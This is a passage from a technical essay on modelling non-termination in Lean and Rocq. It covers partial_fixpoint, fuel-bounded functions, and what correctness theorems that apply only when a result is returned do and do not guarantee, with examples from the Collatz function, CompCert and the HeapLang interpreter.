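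The three test inputs now have different values in the logic. `stepsO 1` is `some 0`, `stepsO 27` is `some 111`, and `stepsO 0` is `none`. The compiled program agrees on the first two, but on 0 it calls itself until it runs out of stack space instead of returning `none`. The claim that `stepsO n` is never `none` for positive n is the Collatz conjecture, so proving total correctness is as hard as before.

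### Two meanings of none

In `findIndex`, `none` is also an ordinary answer, meaning that no element passed the test. The theorem `findIndex p xs = none` cannot distinguish this from a search that never ended. For `findIndex` as written, a reader can see from the code that the recursion ends with the list. Here is a variant that calls itself on the empty list instead of returning `none`:

```
def findIndexLoop (p : α → Bool) (xs : List α) : Option Nat :=
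  match xs with
  | []      => findIndexLoop p []
  | y :: ys =>
    if p y then some 0
    else (· + 1) <$> findIndexLoop p ys
partial_fixpoint
```

The partial correctness theorem with the motive "xs is not empty" proves that `findIndexLoop p [] = none`. Induction on the list then shows that the two functions are equal on every input, so every theorem about one is true of the other, including theorems about when the result is `none`. But when the programs run and no element passes the test, `findIndexLoop` hangs and the other function returns `none`.

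A caller can be misled in the same way. If code prints "not found" when the result is `none`, one can prove that it produces that message, but the user never sees the message when the code calls `findIndexLoop`.

The remedy is a return type with separate values for failure and non-termination. In Protzenko's (2025) thread *reasoning about the outcome of `partial_fixpoint`*, Son Ho described a type `Result` with three constructors: `ok` carries a value, `fail` represents a failed computation, and `div` represents divergence (non-termination). He wanted a theorem that covers `ok` and `fail` but not `div`. Lean could not generate one because the partial correctness theorem is hardcoded for `Option`, as Breitner confirmed.

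Ho derived his own theorem from `fixpoint_induct`, a more general theorem that Lean generates for every partial fixpoint. It proves that the whole function has a property if F preserves the property and the property is admissible, meaning that if it holds for every function in a chain, it holds for the chain's least upper bound. "The function returns `none` somewhere" is not admissible. It can hold for every approximation of a function that always terminates but fail for the function itself, because each approximation covers only a limited recursion depth. For his derivation, Ho proved that statements of the form "if the result is r and r is not `div`, then P" are admissible.

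In the same thread, Robin Arnez shows a way to reason about a function with a plain return type. His example takes integers a and b, subtracts 2 from a and adds 1 to b until a is 0, and then returns b. It terminates only if a is even and not negative. He defined a domain predicate by hand, like those in Rocq, and proved that the result is at least b whenever the predicate holds. Without that condition the claim is false, because starting from a = 1, the function's equation makes the result the same at every step while b grows without limit, so b eventually exceeds the result.

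### Proving termination after the definition

McCarthy's 91 function needed the Braga method in Rocq because its termination proof depends on what the function returns. With `partial_fixpoint`, the definition comes first and the proof later. The plain version with f(f(n + 11)) is no use here, since the inner call is not in tail position. (Lean used to report this mistake with a confusing message about an unknown constant, which version 4.33.0 replaced with a monotonicity error, according to the release notes from Lean.) Breitner therefore changes the return type to `Option Nat`. In Lean's `do` notation, his definition amounts to:

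```
def f91 (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if 100 < n then some (n - 10)
  else do
    let m ← f91 (n + 11)
    f91 m
partial_fixpoint
```

The arrow gives the name m to the number from the first call. If the first call returns `none`, so does the whole function.

Lean accepts this without any termination argument, and `f91 42` evaluates to `some 91`. Breitner proves that the function returns `some (n - 10)` for n > 100, which takes one unfolding, and `some 91` for n ≤ 100. The second proof distinguishes the same two ranges as the termination proof in Rocq. It applies the theorem recursively to n + 11 and 91 for n < 90, and to n + 1 for n from 90 to 99. The measure 101 − n decreases each time, and Lean finds a termination argument for this recursive proof automatically. The proof can refer to the function's results because `f91` is already defined when the proof starts, which is not the case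 in a definition by well-founded recursion.

Together the two theorems show that `f91 n` is never `none`. Since `none` stands for non-termination, this proves that the function terminates, which no theorem about a function marked `partial` can do. However, the proof covers only the function's own recursion. For example, a function defined as `some (min f)`, with Dorais's `min`, is provably never `none` but never returns.

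Breitner can now remove the `Option` again. He defines `f91!` as the number inside `f91 n`, using the proof that there is one. In the thread *McCarthy 91 function using partial_fixpoint* (Breitner, 2025), he also proves that the new function satisfies the equation he could not use at the start:

f91! n = if n > 100 then n − 10 else f91! (f91! (n + 11)).

This takes a few general lemmas about extracting values from `Option`, and he suggests that Lean might one day automate the whole construction.

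Markus Himmel replied with a shorter alternative that uses well-founded recursion, taken from the tutorial *Lean by Example*. The function returns a number m together with a proof that m ≥ n − 10. The inner call on n + 11 therefore returns at least n + 1, which shows that 101 − n decreases at the outer call. This termination proof doesn't require knowing in advance that the answer is 91. But Lean timed out when Himmel asked for the function's induction principle, and Breitner thought the approach could become tedious for larger functions.

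Breitner explored how to supply termination proofs after defining a function by well-founded recursion, in a blog post about "extrinsic" termination proofs that he described as a dead end. The idea resembles `extrinsicFix` from the previous section, where the equation is available only after the user proves termination. A partial fixpoint has its equation from the start, at every input, but the function must belong to one of the two admitted classes. `log2` adds 1 after each recursive call, so it would have to return an `Option` to qualify.

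### While and repeat loops

Lean programmers can also write imperative code with `while` and `repeat` loops. Until 2026, these loops relied on a library function marked `partial`. In *open `Lean.Loop` / `repeat` and `while` notation to proofs*, Arnez (2025) posted a replacement built with `partial_fixpoint`, which has an unfolding equation. The loops were still opaque nine months later, when Bentkamp (2025) asked in *Verifying while loops (with mvcgen)* whether anyone was working on the problem. Sebastian Graf, one of Lean's developers, thought a fix in the second quarter of 2026 was realistic.

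In June 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026), it became possible to prove theorems about `while` and `repeat` loops without changing existing source code. Lean translates a `while` loop into a `repeat` loop that exits when the condition fails, and a `repeat` loop into a `for` loop over an endless object called `Lean.Loop`. The `for` loop now uses a library function that 4.31.0 introduced as `whileM` and that the current documentation of Lean's *Init.While* calls `repeatM`. This function runs the loop body on the current state. The body returns either a new state, with which the loop continues, or a final result.

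Lean's *Init.Internal.Order.While* contains the unfolding equation, by which a loop equals one run of its body, followed by the same loop if the body does not exit the loop. The theorem requires a monad with a `MonadTail` instance and an inhabited result type. The instance lets Lean build the loop's least fixpoint, which shows that the equation has a solution. As with `partial`, the compiler uses separate code that loops.

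A Collatz loop defined in a monad that meets this condition can keep the current number m and a counter k. Each use of the equation leads from the state (m, k) to (next(m), k + 1), as in `stepsAcc`. From (27, 0), 111 steps lead to (1, 111), where the loop stops, so a user can prove that the count is 111. From (0, 0), a user can apply the equation forever without reaching a result.

Most users will prove things about these loops with the tactic `mvcgen` rather than unfold them by hand. `mvcgen` breaks a claim about an imperative program into smaller statements to prove, and Lean 4.31.0 gave it rules for these loops. The user provides an invariant, which is a property that every iteration preserves, and a variant, which is a natural number that every iteration decreases. Because the variant is mandatory, a proof by this rule establishes total correctness. A Collatz loop that starts at 0 has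 no variant. Programmers who only want partial correctness can instead write the loop as a recursive function that returns an `Option` and use the theorem Lean generates for it.

Lean has since begun to add contracts, which let a programmer state a function's requirements and guarantees in its definition. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1* (2026) gives the example of a function that returns an `Option`, with a guarantee that is `False` for `none` and 2v ≤ n for `some v`. If `none` stands for non-termination, such a guarantee implies that the function terminates. Replacing `False` with `True` would leave only partial correctness.

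## Fuel-bounded functions in Rocq

Rocq has no built-in counterpart to Lean's `partial_fixpoint`. Programmers who cannot prove that a function terminates often add fuel to it, which the survey *QED at Large* (2020) describes as a common technique in languages of total functions. Here is the Collatz function with a fuel argument that counts down to zero:

```
Fixpoint stepsF (fuel n : nat) : option nat :=
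  match fuel with
  | 0 => None
  | S fuel' =>
    match n with
    | 1 => Some 0
    | _ => option_map S (stepsF fuel' (next n))
    end
  end.
```

`option_map S` adds 1 to the number inside `Some` and leaves `None` unchanged. Rocq accepts the definition because `fuel'` is a subterm of `fuel`, so the recursion is structural however `n` changes.

The function tests the fuel before it looks at n, so an input that takes k steps needs k + 1 units. The number 6 takes 8 steps, so `stepsF 8 6` is `None` and `stepsF 9 6` is `Some 8`. For 27, the function returns `None` with 111 units or fewer and `Some 111` with 112 or more. Rocq's kernel can compute these values, so `reflexivity` proves `stepsF 112 27 = Some 111`. For 0, each recursive call is again on 0 with one less unit, so induction on `fuel` proves that `stepsF fuel 0 = None` for every `fuel`.

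The unfolding equation relates two different amounts of fuel. For n other than 1 it is

stepsF (k + 1) n = option_map S (stepsF k (next n)).

At n = 0, the original equation made a number equal to its own successor. The fuel-bounded equation leads to no such contradiction because `None` satisfies it for every k.

Lean builds `stepsO` as the limit, over all k, of the approximations Fᵏ(⊥), which return the same values as `stepsF k`. A Rocq programmer who wants to run `stepsF` has to choose one k. On input 0, where the compiled `stepsO` doesn't stop, `stepsF` returns `None` once it has used up its fuel, unless it runs out of stack space first.

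### What to return when the fuel runs out

Instead of `None`, the function could return an ordinary number when the fuel reaches zero. Let `stepsZ` be the same function with return type `nat` and the value 0 at zero fuel:

| Fuel | `stepsF` on 27 | `stepsZ` on 27 | `stepsF` on 0 | `stepsZ` on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 5 | None | 5 |
| 111 | None | 111 | None | 111 |
| 200 | Some 111 | 111 | None | 200 |

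When `stepsZ` runs out of fuel, it returns the amount of fuel it started with, because it has added 1 for each unit. The theorems `stepsZ 200 27 = 111` and `stepsZ 200 0 = 200` have the same form, but only the first gives a Collatz count.

`None` avoids this confusion unless the function also returns it for another reason. Prosa's *Fixpoint Search*, part of a Rocq library for analysing real-time systems, looks for a number x with f(x) = x by applying f repeatedly. It returns `None` if the values pass a given limit, called the horizon, or if the fuel runs out. Suppose f always returns 7, the search starts at 0 and the horizon is 10. With 2 units of fuel the search finds 7, but with 1 unit it returns `None`, although 7 is within the horizon. If the horizon is 5, it returns `None` with any amount of fuel. A caller who receives `None` therefore needs to know that the fuel was sufficient before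 concluding that there is no solution within the horizon.

Confusing the two kinds of failure is more dangerous when a program responds to failure by trying something else. *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (De Santo, Barrière and Pit-Claudel, 2024) translates the official specification of JavaScript's regular expressions into Rocq. Its functions return `Success` with a result, `Failure` for a broken assertion or similar error, or `OutOfFuel`. A failed match is an ordinary result inside `Success`.

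If running out of fuel instead counted as a failed match, the matcher could return a wrong answer that looks like a normal one. For example, in the expression `a*b|a`, the left alternative (any number of a's followed by a b) has priority and matches the whole string "aaab". With too little fuel for three repetitions, the matcher would treat the left alternative as failed, try the right one, and report a match for "a" alone. More fuel would change this answer. With a separate `OutOfFuel` result, the matcher stops and passes that result up to the caller.

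### An evaluator for a small language

An interpreter is the standard example of a function that needs fuel. The *ImpCEvalFun* chapter of *Software Foundations*, an online Rocq textbook, develops one for Imp, a language with assignment, sequencing, `if` and `while`. The interpreter takes a command and a starting state, which assigns a number to every variable, and computes the final state.

The chapter's first evaluator recurses on the command and skips `while` loops, a case its source code marks as "bogus". To run a loop properly, the evaluator would have to run the body and then call itself on the same loop. Rocq rejects that definition because the recursive call is not on a smaller part of the command.

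The second evaluator takes an extra argument i, a number that the chapter calls an index, and lowers it by one at every recursive call. When i reaches zero, the evaluator returns the empty state, in which every variable is 0. *ImpCEvalFun* notes that returning the current state would be no better, because the result would still be wrong. A caller cannot tell this empty state from the final state of a program that sets all its variables to 0.

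The third evaluator therefore returns an `option state`, with `None` at zero. The final version does the same with shorter notation. Its cases for sequencing and loops amount to this, with some names changed:

```
| <{ c1 ; c2 }> =>
    match eval st c1 i' with
    | Some mid => eval mid c2 i'
    | None => None
    end
| <{ while b do body end }> =>
    if beval st b then
      match eval st body i' with
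      | Some mid => eval mid c i'
      | None => None
      end
    else Some st
```

Here `c` is the whole loop, and `i'` is one less than the current index.

The index limits how deeply the calls nest, not the total number of evaluation steps, because the code for sequencing passes the same `i'` to both halves. For example, the chapter tests a program that sets X to 2 and then uses an `if` to choose between two more assignments. Evaluating it takes four calls, one each for the sequence, the first assignment, the `if` and the chosen assignment, but they nest only three deep, so an index of 3 is enough. The difference between the number of calls and their depth grows quickly with nested loops. Four nested loops of 100 iterations each run the innermost body 100 million times, yet an index of about 410 suffices. A single loop of 500 iterations needs a larger index, 501.

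*Clocked Definitions in HOL* (Kumar and Myreen, 2018) compares the possible designs for a similar language in another proof assistant, where fuel is called a clock. The evaluators differ in which calls use up the clock and in whether it limits depth or length.

An evaluator that uses fuel on every call makes trivial program transformations hard to verify. In the evaluator from Software Foundations, `skip` needs an index of 1 and `skip; skip` needs 2, so their results differ at index 1 even though both commands do nothing. Kumar and Myreen need three assumptions about the clock to prove that inserting `skip` into a sequence changes nothing. If the clock decreases only when a loop repeats, they can prove the equation without any assumptions.

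Rocq can also express the design in which only loops use fuel. In *Introduction to Rocq* (Azevedo de Amorim, 2026), the main evaluator recurses on the command and passes each loop to a helper, `iter`, which recurses on the fuel. `iter` runs the loop's code once before it tests the fuel, so the fuel counts only the iterations after the first. A Collatz function written in this order would need 111 units of fuel for the input 27 instead of 112.

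An evaluator that limits the length of a run instead of its depth has to return the unused fuel and pass it to the next command. Two loops of 10 iterations, one after the other, then need 20 units, whereas a depth limit of 10 is enough for both. Termination becomes harder to prove, because the proof has to show that a command never returns more fuel than it received, before the function that runs the commands has been defined. Kumar and Myreen insert a check that lowers the returned fuel if it has increased. Once the function is defined, they prove that this never happens and remove the check from its equations. The same problem arises with Rocq's guard checker in a loop, because the fuel left over from the body is not syntactically a subterm of the earlier fuel.

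### When the amount of fuel does not matter

A theorem about `stepsF 112 27` concerns one amount of fuel. Three kinds of lemma turn such theorems into statements about the function without fuel.

Monotonicity means that more fuel never changes a result that the function has already returned. If `stepsF f n = Some k` and f ≤ g, then `stepsF g n = Some k`. The proof is by induction on f:

- If f is 0, the function returned `None`, so there is nothing to prove.
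- If f is f' + 1, then g is g' + 1 for some g' ≥ f'. For n = 1, both calls return `Some 0`.
- For any other n, the result k came from a recursive call on next(n) with fuel f', which returned `Some (k - 1)`. By the induction hypothesis the same call with fuel g' returns `Some (k - 1)` too, and adding 1 gives `Some k`.

The induction hypothesis must cover every input because the recursive call is on next(n) rather than n. Monotonicity fails for `stepsZ`, whose result for 27 changes from 5 to 111 as the fuel grows, and for a matcher that treats running out of fuel as a failed match. Where monotonicity holds, two amounts of fuel cannot produce different numbers, because the larger amount would have to produce both.

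Agreement connects the evaluator with a definition that has no fuel in it. Imp has an evaluation relation, written `st =[ c ]=> st'`, which is an inductive relation with one or two rules for each kind of command. One of the rules for `while` applies when the test is true. If the body takes st to mid and the loop takes mid to st', then the loop takes st to st'. Software Foundations proves that the two definitions coincide:

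```
st =[ c ]=> st'  <->  exists i, ceval_step st c i = Some st'
```

The right-to-left proof is by induction on the index. If the evaluator returned a state for `c1; c2`, both inner calls returned states at index i', so the induction hypothesis gives a derivation for each half, and the sequencing rule joins them. The left-to-right proof is by induction on the derivation. It needs monotonicity because the induction hypotheses give an index i₁ for `c1` and a possibly different i₂ for `c2`, but the evaluator runs both halves at the same index. By monotonicity, each half still returns its state at index i₁ + i₂, so the evaluator returns a state for the whole sequence at i₁ + i₂ + 1.

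The chapter then uses the theorem to show that evaluation is deterministic. If a command led from one state to two different final states, the evaluator would return each of them at some index, and at the sum of the two indices it would have to return both.

For a program that never terminates, both sides of the equivalence are false, but nontermination can still be expressed as the evaluator returning `None` at every index. *Functional Big-step Semantics*, by Owens, Myreen and colleagues, uses this idea to classify all programs in its language. A program terminates if some clock value yields a result, diverges if every clock value yields a timeout, and crashes otherwise. This classification can distinguish crashes from divergence because the evaluator returns different results for errors and timeouts.

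Neither monotonicity nor agreement shows that a sufficient amount of fuel exists. To show this, the programmer has to find a bound that can be computed from the input. The base-2 logarithm from the section on well-founded recursion, rewritten with fuel as `log2F`, never returns `None` if the fuel is greater than n. The proof is by induction on the fuel. For n = 0 and n = 1, the function returns at once. For larger n, it calls itself on a number m < n with one unit less fuel, so the remaining fuel is still greater than m and the induction hypothesis applies. The proof uses only one fact about the function, m < n, which the well-founded definition also required. A programmer can now define `log2 n` as the number inside `log2F (S n) n`, with any value in the unreachable branch for `None`. Lean's hidden fuel for natural-number measures works on the same principle.

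De Santo and colleagues needed a bound for the function that matches a repeated expression such as `a*`. Its initial fuel is

minimum repetitions + remaining characters + 1.

Matching `a*` at the start of "aaab" gets 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 units of fuel. Each repetition either counts towards the required minimum or must consume a character, since JavaScript forbids optional repetitions that match the empty string. The proof also relies on the invariant that when the inner expression's matcher hands over to the rest of the match, it has never moved backwards in the string. Some expressions read the string from right to left, so the full proof measures progress in the direction of reading. De Santo and colleagues conclude that no regular expression that passes JavaScript's initial error checks produces `OutOfFuel`. They had also tried to express termination through more informative types, but found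 the fuel version easier to update and reuse.

A program with bounded fuel can still be very slow. The JavaScript engine that De Santo and colleagues extracted passed 495 of 498 core tests in the official test suite, and the other three timed out after billions of character comparisons.

No bound can exist if the function loops forever on some inputs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a version of Lean's type checker written in Lean, faces this problem because type checking never finishes on certain contrived definitions. It uses fuel for the recursive calls that are not otherwise guaranteed to terminate, and reports a separate `deepRecursion` error when the fuel runs out.

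For the Collatz function, a bound would be a function B such that `stepsF (B n) n` is never `None` for positive n. Proving that any particular B works would prove the Collatz conjecture.

### Loops with unlimited fuel

Nowak and Rusu (2023) remove the fuel argument from the finished function by supplying an infinite amount of fuel. They start from the same approximations as Lean's `partial_fixpoint`, written as a function that takes fuel and returns `None` when the fuel is zero. If the function's body F is monotone, the result for a given input is either `None` for every amount of fuel, or `None` up to some amount and a single fixed value for all larger amounts.

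Nowak and Rusu then add an element ∞ to the natural numbers and extend the fuelled function to it by continuity. They define f as the function with fuel ∞, which returns the value that some finite amount of fuel produces, or `None` if no finite amount produces one. Each recursive call uses one unit of fuel, but ∞ − 1 is still ∞, so f satisfies the original equation f = F(f). They also prove that f is the least solution.

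The equation requires a further condition on F, which Nowak and Rusu call preservation of continuity. It excludes, for example, a body that returns a number only if infinitely many recursive calls have all returned numbers. Fixpoint theorems usually require F itself to be continuous, which Nowak and Rusu found difficult to prove in Rocq. Even for the successor function on the numbers with ∞, proving continuity took them hundreds of lines, while proving preservation of continuity for `while` loops took ten.

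The result is a `while` loop with an unfolding equation and this theorem, where c is the condition, b the body and s the starting state:

```
while c b s = Some x <->
  exists fuel, while_fuel fuel c b s = Some x
```

A loop therefore terminates with a result exactly when some finite amount of fuel gives that result. Users can prove facts about `while` by induction on the fuel, although the fuel does not appear in the program or its specification. Nowak and Rusu prove their rule for loop invariants this way and apply it to a program that counts the elements of a linked list in memory. Whenever the program returns, the count is correct. A separate theorem shows that it returns if the list has an end. If the links form a circle, the program's value in the logic is `None`.

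*Inductive Reasoning for Coinductive Types* (2023) also extends a fuelled iteration to infinite fuel by continuity and uses it to define the repetition operator on regular languages.

Rocq cannot evaluate a loop of this kind in general. If it could, it would return `None` for every loop that runs forever, which would solve the halting problem. Since Rocq can evaluate any function that uses no axioms, a `while` with these properties must depend on an axiom. To run a loop inside Rocq, the user has to use the version with finite fuel.

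### Fuel in the extracted program

Unlike an accessibility proof, fuel is an ordinary number that affects the result, so extraction keeps it. The OCaml version of `stepsF` takes fuel as an argument and tests it at every call, so whoever calls the program has to choose a value. The test function in Software Foundations uses 500, so a loop with 600 iterations would return `None`.

A huge number is hard to use as fuel because a `nat` is a chain of successors, and a trillion of them would not fit into memory. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes two ways around this in Leroy's compiler CompCert and a variant of it.

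CompCert stores the fuel as a binary number. Recursion on binary numbers needs its own induction principle, which makes the definitions slightly harder to work with. Some of CompCert's search procedures, including one that analyses how data flows through a program, may run for up to 10¹² iterations before returning an error or a default value. Even at a billion iterations per second, using up this fuel would take about 17 minutes. Monniaux and Boulmé argue that a termination proof would be of little practical use here, since a user cannot distinguish a program that takes far too long from one that never stops. Running out of fuel with an error also cannot invalidate CompCert's correctness theorem, because the theorem covers only successful compilations.

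CompCert-SSA, a variant of CompCert, declares `fuel` as an axiom of type `nat` with no value. Extraction replaces it with the OCaml definition `let rec fuel = S fuel`, a number that is its own successor. The extracted program can therefore keep subtracting one without ever reaching zero.

If we ran the Collatz function with this `fuel`, the theorems and the program would no longer match exactly. For n = 0, we can prove in Rocq that `stepsF fuel 0 = None`, since the result is `None` for any natural number used as fuel, but the program never returns. For n = 27, the program returns `Some 111`, but we can prove only that the result is `None` or `Some 111`, because the axiom might stand for a number below 112. For n = 1, we can prove only that the result is `None` or `Some 0`.

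Any number that the program returns is still correct, because the program examines only finitely many units of fuel before it returns, and a large enough ordinary number as fuel would have given the same result. Monniaux and Boulmé found no problem with the trick in CompCert-SSA, but they point out that it breaks if the program can also test whether two numbers occupy the same place in memory. Their example removes one unit from `fuel` and uses this test to compare the remainder with the original. A Rocq proof shows that the program never returns true, since no natural number is its own successor, but the extracted code does return true.

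## Theorems that apply only when a result is returned

Most theorems about fuel-bounded functions are like CompCert's correctness theorem, which covers only successful compilations. They have this form:

if f fuel x = Some y, then P x y.

The theorem that Lean generates for a partial fixpoint into `Option` also has this form, without the fuel. Even a function that never returns a result can satisfy it, such as this one in Rocq:

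```
Definition never (fuel n : nat) : option nat := None.

Theorem never_correct :
  forall (P : nat -> nat -> Prop) fuel n k,
    never fuel n = Some k -> P n k.
Proof. intros P fuel n k H. discriminate H. Qed.
```

The tactic `discriminate` finishes a proof whose hypothesis equates two different constructors, here `None` and `Some k`. The theorem is vacuous because `never` returns no results. It holds for any property P, even one that no number has, so `never` meets this kind of specification for Collatz counts, square roots and the next prime.

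The monotonicity lemma from the previous section doesn't expose the problem, because `never` has no results for extra fuel to change. `never` also satisfies the half of the agreement theorem that starts from a returned result. It fails only the other half, which requires the function to find every answer that exists.

A function can also satisfy such a theorem while returning results only for easy inputs. Suppose a programmer changes `stepsF` to return `None` as soon as n exceeds 1,000. The sequence from 27 exceeds this limit, so the new function returns `None` for 27 however much fuel it has. The old correctness proof needs one more case, which is trivial. In general, replacing some of a function's results with `None` cannot make a theorem of this form false.

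### Four theorems about the Collatz function

We write `Right n k` when k is the right Collatz count for n. The weakest correctness theorem fixes the amount of fuel:

```
forall n k, stepsF 100 n = Some k -> Right n k
```

With 100 units, `stepsF` returns `Some 8` for n = 6, so the theorem establishes that 8 is the right count. The function returns `None` for 15 of the numbers from 1 to 100, including 27, which needs 112 units. The theorem gives no count for these numbers. For n = 0, the theorem implies that the function cannot return a number, because no number of applications takes 0 to 1 and `Right 0 k` is therefore false for every k.

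A stronger theorem covers every amount of fuel:

```
forall fuel n k, stepsF fuel n = Some k -> Right n k
```

With this theorem, a user can run the function on 27 with 112 units of fuel, get `Some 111` and conclude that 111 is correct. The theorem also implies that the function returns `None` on 0 with any amount of fuel. But it does not imply that some amount of fuel is enough for 27, since `never` satisfies the theorem too. The user learns that 112 units are enough only by running the function.

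To exclude `never`, we can add a theorem that some amount of fuel suffices whenever n reaches 1:

```
forall n, (exists j, Nat.iter j next n = 1) ->
  exists fuel k, stepsF fuel n = Some k
```

`Nat.iter j next n` applies `next` to n j times. The proof shows by induction on j that j + 1 units of fuel are enough. If n is 1, the function returns at once. Otherwise next(n) reaches 1 after j − 1 applications, so j units are enough for next(n), and n needs one more. The proof doesn't have to show that n reaches 1, because the precondition assumes it. To use the theorem for 27, someone has to supply j = 111 and check that 27 reaches 1 after 111 applications. The precondition is false for 0. If we replaced it with n > 0, the theorem would be the Collatz conjecture.

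The theorem lets the fuel depend on n, so the order of the quantifiers matters. No single amount of fuel is enough for every n that reaches 1, because 2ᵏ takes k steps to get there.

The theorem for all fuels is still necessary because a function can return the right answer with some fuel and a wrong one with less. For example, a function that wraps the result of `stepsZ` in `Some` returns the right count for 27 when it has enough fuel, but returns `Some 5` when it has 5 units.

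The most useful addition is a bound that the caller can compute. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, 97 takes the most steps, 118, so Rocq can prove the following by running the function on all hundred inputs:

```
forall n, 1 <= n <= 100 -> exists k, stepsF 119 n = Some k
```

The caller knows how much fuel to pass if a theorem gives a bound, but has to try 1, 2, 3 and so on if the theorem shows only that enough fuel exists. In Rocq, the search function from the Equations tutorial can try these values, because the existence theorem provides the proof that the search function takes as an argument.

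| Theorem | n = 6 | n = 27 | n = 0 | True of `never`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result at fuel 100 is right | 8 is right | Gives no count | Function returns `None` at fuel 100 | Yes |
| Every result at any fuel is right | 8 is right | 111 is right | Function returns `None` at every fuel | Yes |
| In addition, some fuel suffices if n reaches 1 | Function returns 8 at some fuel | Function returns 111 at some fuel | Precondition is false | No |
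| In addition, 119 units suffice from 1 to 100 | Function returns 8 at fuel 119 | Function returns 111 at fuel 119 | Outside the range | No |

### Default values in place of None

All these theorems rely on `None` to mark runs that ended early. `stepsZ` returns an ordinary number when a run ends early, so the claim that all its results are right is false.

A weaker property can also be true of the default value, which makes the theorem provable but misleading. Software Foundations' *Selection Sort* defines a sorting function that repeatedly moves the smallest remaining element to the output and returns the empty list when its fuel runs out. With 3 units of fuel, it turns [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] into [1, 1, 3]. The output is in order for every amount of fuel, including zero, where it is the empty list. We can therefore prove that the output is always in order, even though the function may have dropped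 most of its input.

The full specification also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, and this requirement fails if the fuel is less than the length of the list. Software Foundations avoids the problem by defining the sort that users call to supply fuel equal to the list's length.

Returning a default value when fuel runs out is sometimes safe. A function that checks whether an answer is acceptable can return `false` in that case, as long as callers rely only on the theorem that `true` implies an acceptable answer. That theorem would usually fail if the default were `true`. But reading `false` as proof that the answer is wrong is the same mistake as reporting a failed match when the matcher runs out of fuel.

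### A compiler that always fails

Anyone who reads a theorem of this form as a guarantee that the program works is assuming something the theorem leaves out. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, is explicit about this for CompCert. He models a compiler as a total function Comp that takes a source program S and returns either OK(C), where C is compiled code, or Error. The compiler is verified if someone has proved that, for all S and C,

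Comp(S) = OK(C) implies S ≈ C,

where S ≈ C means that C preserves the behavior of S. Leroy points out that a compiler that returns Error for every program is "verified, although useless". He regards success on the programs people want to compile as a question of quality, not correctness, and leaves it to testing.

A theorem that applies only when a result is returned does not rule out failure, and this omission is more serious when several programs are combined. The version of CompCert that Leroy describes has 14 passes, and it returns Error if any one of them does. Leroy calls it trivial to show that running two verified compilers in sequence gives another verified compiler, and the same proof works even if one of them always fails.

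Theorems of this form also give programmers a poor incentive, because the easiest way to finish a proof that is stuck on a difficult case is to make the function return `None` there. The version of `stepsF` that stops above 1,000 could have been written this way, and its theorem looks the same as the original's.

Leroy replies that a verified compiler never silently produces incorrect code. A reported error delays the programmer, but incorrect code can go unnoticed until it does damage. Success is also much easier to test than correctness, because a single run shows whether the compiler returns OK(C) for a given S. If it does, the theorem establishes that C is correct on all of its inputs. The theorem therefore covers every program that compiles, though users have to run the compiler to find out which programs those are. The reply is less convincing for software that must always return a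 result, such as a controller that has to set a valve every second.

Because a verified compiler is allowed to fail, it can also include unverified code. Leroy describes a validator that takes S and C and returns `true` only if S ≈ C. If the validator is verified, any compiler can produce C. The combined program returns C if the validator accepts it and Error otherwise, which satisfies the definition of a verified compiler. CompCert's developers used this approach for instruction scheduling and for an optimization called lazy code motion. A validator that always returned `false` would satisfy its own correctness theorem, but the combined compiler would always fail.

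The conclusion S ≈ C can also be much stronger than a statement about returned values. CompCert's observable behaviors include termination, running forever and "going wrong", meaning an error such as an out-of-bounds array access. Each behavior also includes the program's input and output. If a source program runs forever without going wrong, the compiled program also runs forever and performs the same input and output. The theorem therefore applies even to source programs that never return a result, provided that the compiler returns a result when compiling them.

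S ≈ C also includes the hypothesis that the source program does not go wrong, so the compiler need not preserve the behavior of a program that does. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy 2009) gives the example of a division by zero whose result the program never uses. An optimization may delete the division, and the compiled program then no longer fails.

### The HeapLang interpreter

Iris is a Rocq framework for proving properties of concurrent programs, and HeapLang is a small programming language that comes with it. The Iris library contains an experimental interpreter for HeapLang, `exec`, which takes fuel and an expression. It returns either a value or one of three errors: `Stuck` for a program that has gone wrong, `Unsupported` for certain operations, and `OutOfFuel`. The correctness theorem, `exec_spec`, has a case for each kind of result:

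- If `exec` returns a value v, the expression can run to v under HeapLang's formal rules.
- If `exec` returns `Stuck`, the expression can run to a point where no rule applies.
- For the other two errors, the conclusion is `True`, the proposition that always holds.

An interpreter that returned `OutOfFuel` for every program would satisfy this theorem. At zero fuel, the real interpreter returns `OutOfFuel` even if the program is already a value. The library also has a lemma called `interpret_complete`, which shows that programs reported as `Stuck` do get stuck. Despite its name, the lemma does not show that the interpreter finds the value of every program that terminates.

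The missing completeness theorem would be false. The interpreter ignores forked threads and runs only the main one. If the main thread loops until another thread changes a value, the interpreter runs out of fuel however much it has, although the program would finish under a fair scheduler. Returning `OutOfFuel` for every amount of fuel therefore doesn't show that the program runs forever.

The theorem establishes only that the program can return the interpreter's value, so a returned value does not show that the program is safe. The documentation gives an example that allocates a memory cell containing 0 and then reads location 1. The interpreter places its first cell at location 1, so it returns 0. HeapLang's rules allow the cell to be anywhere, and in most executions the program gets stuck.

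These limits do little harm in a tool for trying out small programs. A user who sees "out of fuel" can run the program again with more fuel, and the theorem ensures that an error reported as `Stuck` is real. But `exec_spec` would be a poor basis for claiming that a program never crashes.

### Ruling out crashes in programs that run forever

Theorems about fuel-bounded interpreters can establish this stronger claim if they treat a crash as a result. A type soundness theorem shows that programs accepted by a type checker never crash from a type error, such as calling a number as if it were a function. Amin and Rompf, in *Type Soundness Proofs with Definitional Interpreters* (2017), prove such theorems in Rocq for several languages. Their interpreter returns `Timeout` when its fuel runs out. Otherwise it returns `Done Error` for a type error or `Done (Val v)` for a value. Leaving out the variables,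 the theorem for an expression e of type T is:

for every n, if eval n e = Done r, then r = Val v for some v of type T.

This theorem also applies only when a result is returned, but a crash returns the result `Done Error`, which the conclusion rules out. If the interpreter used `None` for both timeouts and type errors, the corresponding theorem would cover only returned values, and a well-typed program could crash without contradicting it.

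The proof is by induction on the fuel n. At n = 0 the interpreter times out and there is nothing to prove. The main case is a function call. The interpreter evaluates the function and the argument with n − 1 units of fuel, and returns `Done Error` if the first result is not a function. By the induction hypothesis, the first result has a function type, and every value of a function type is a function. The interpreter therefore evaluates the function's body, and the induction hypothesis also applies to the body.

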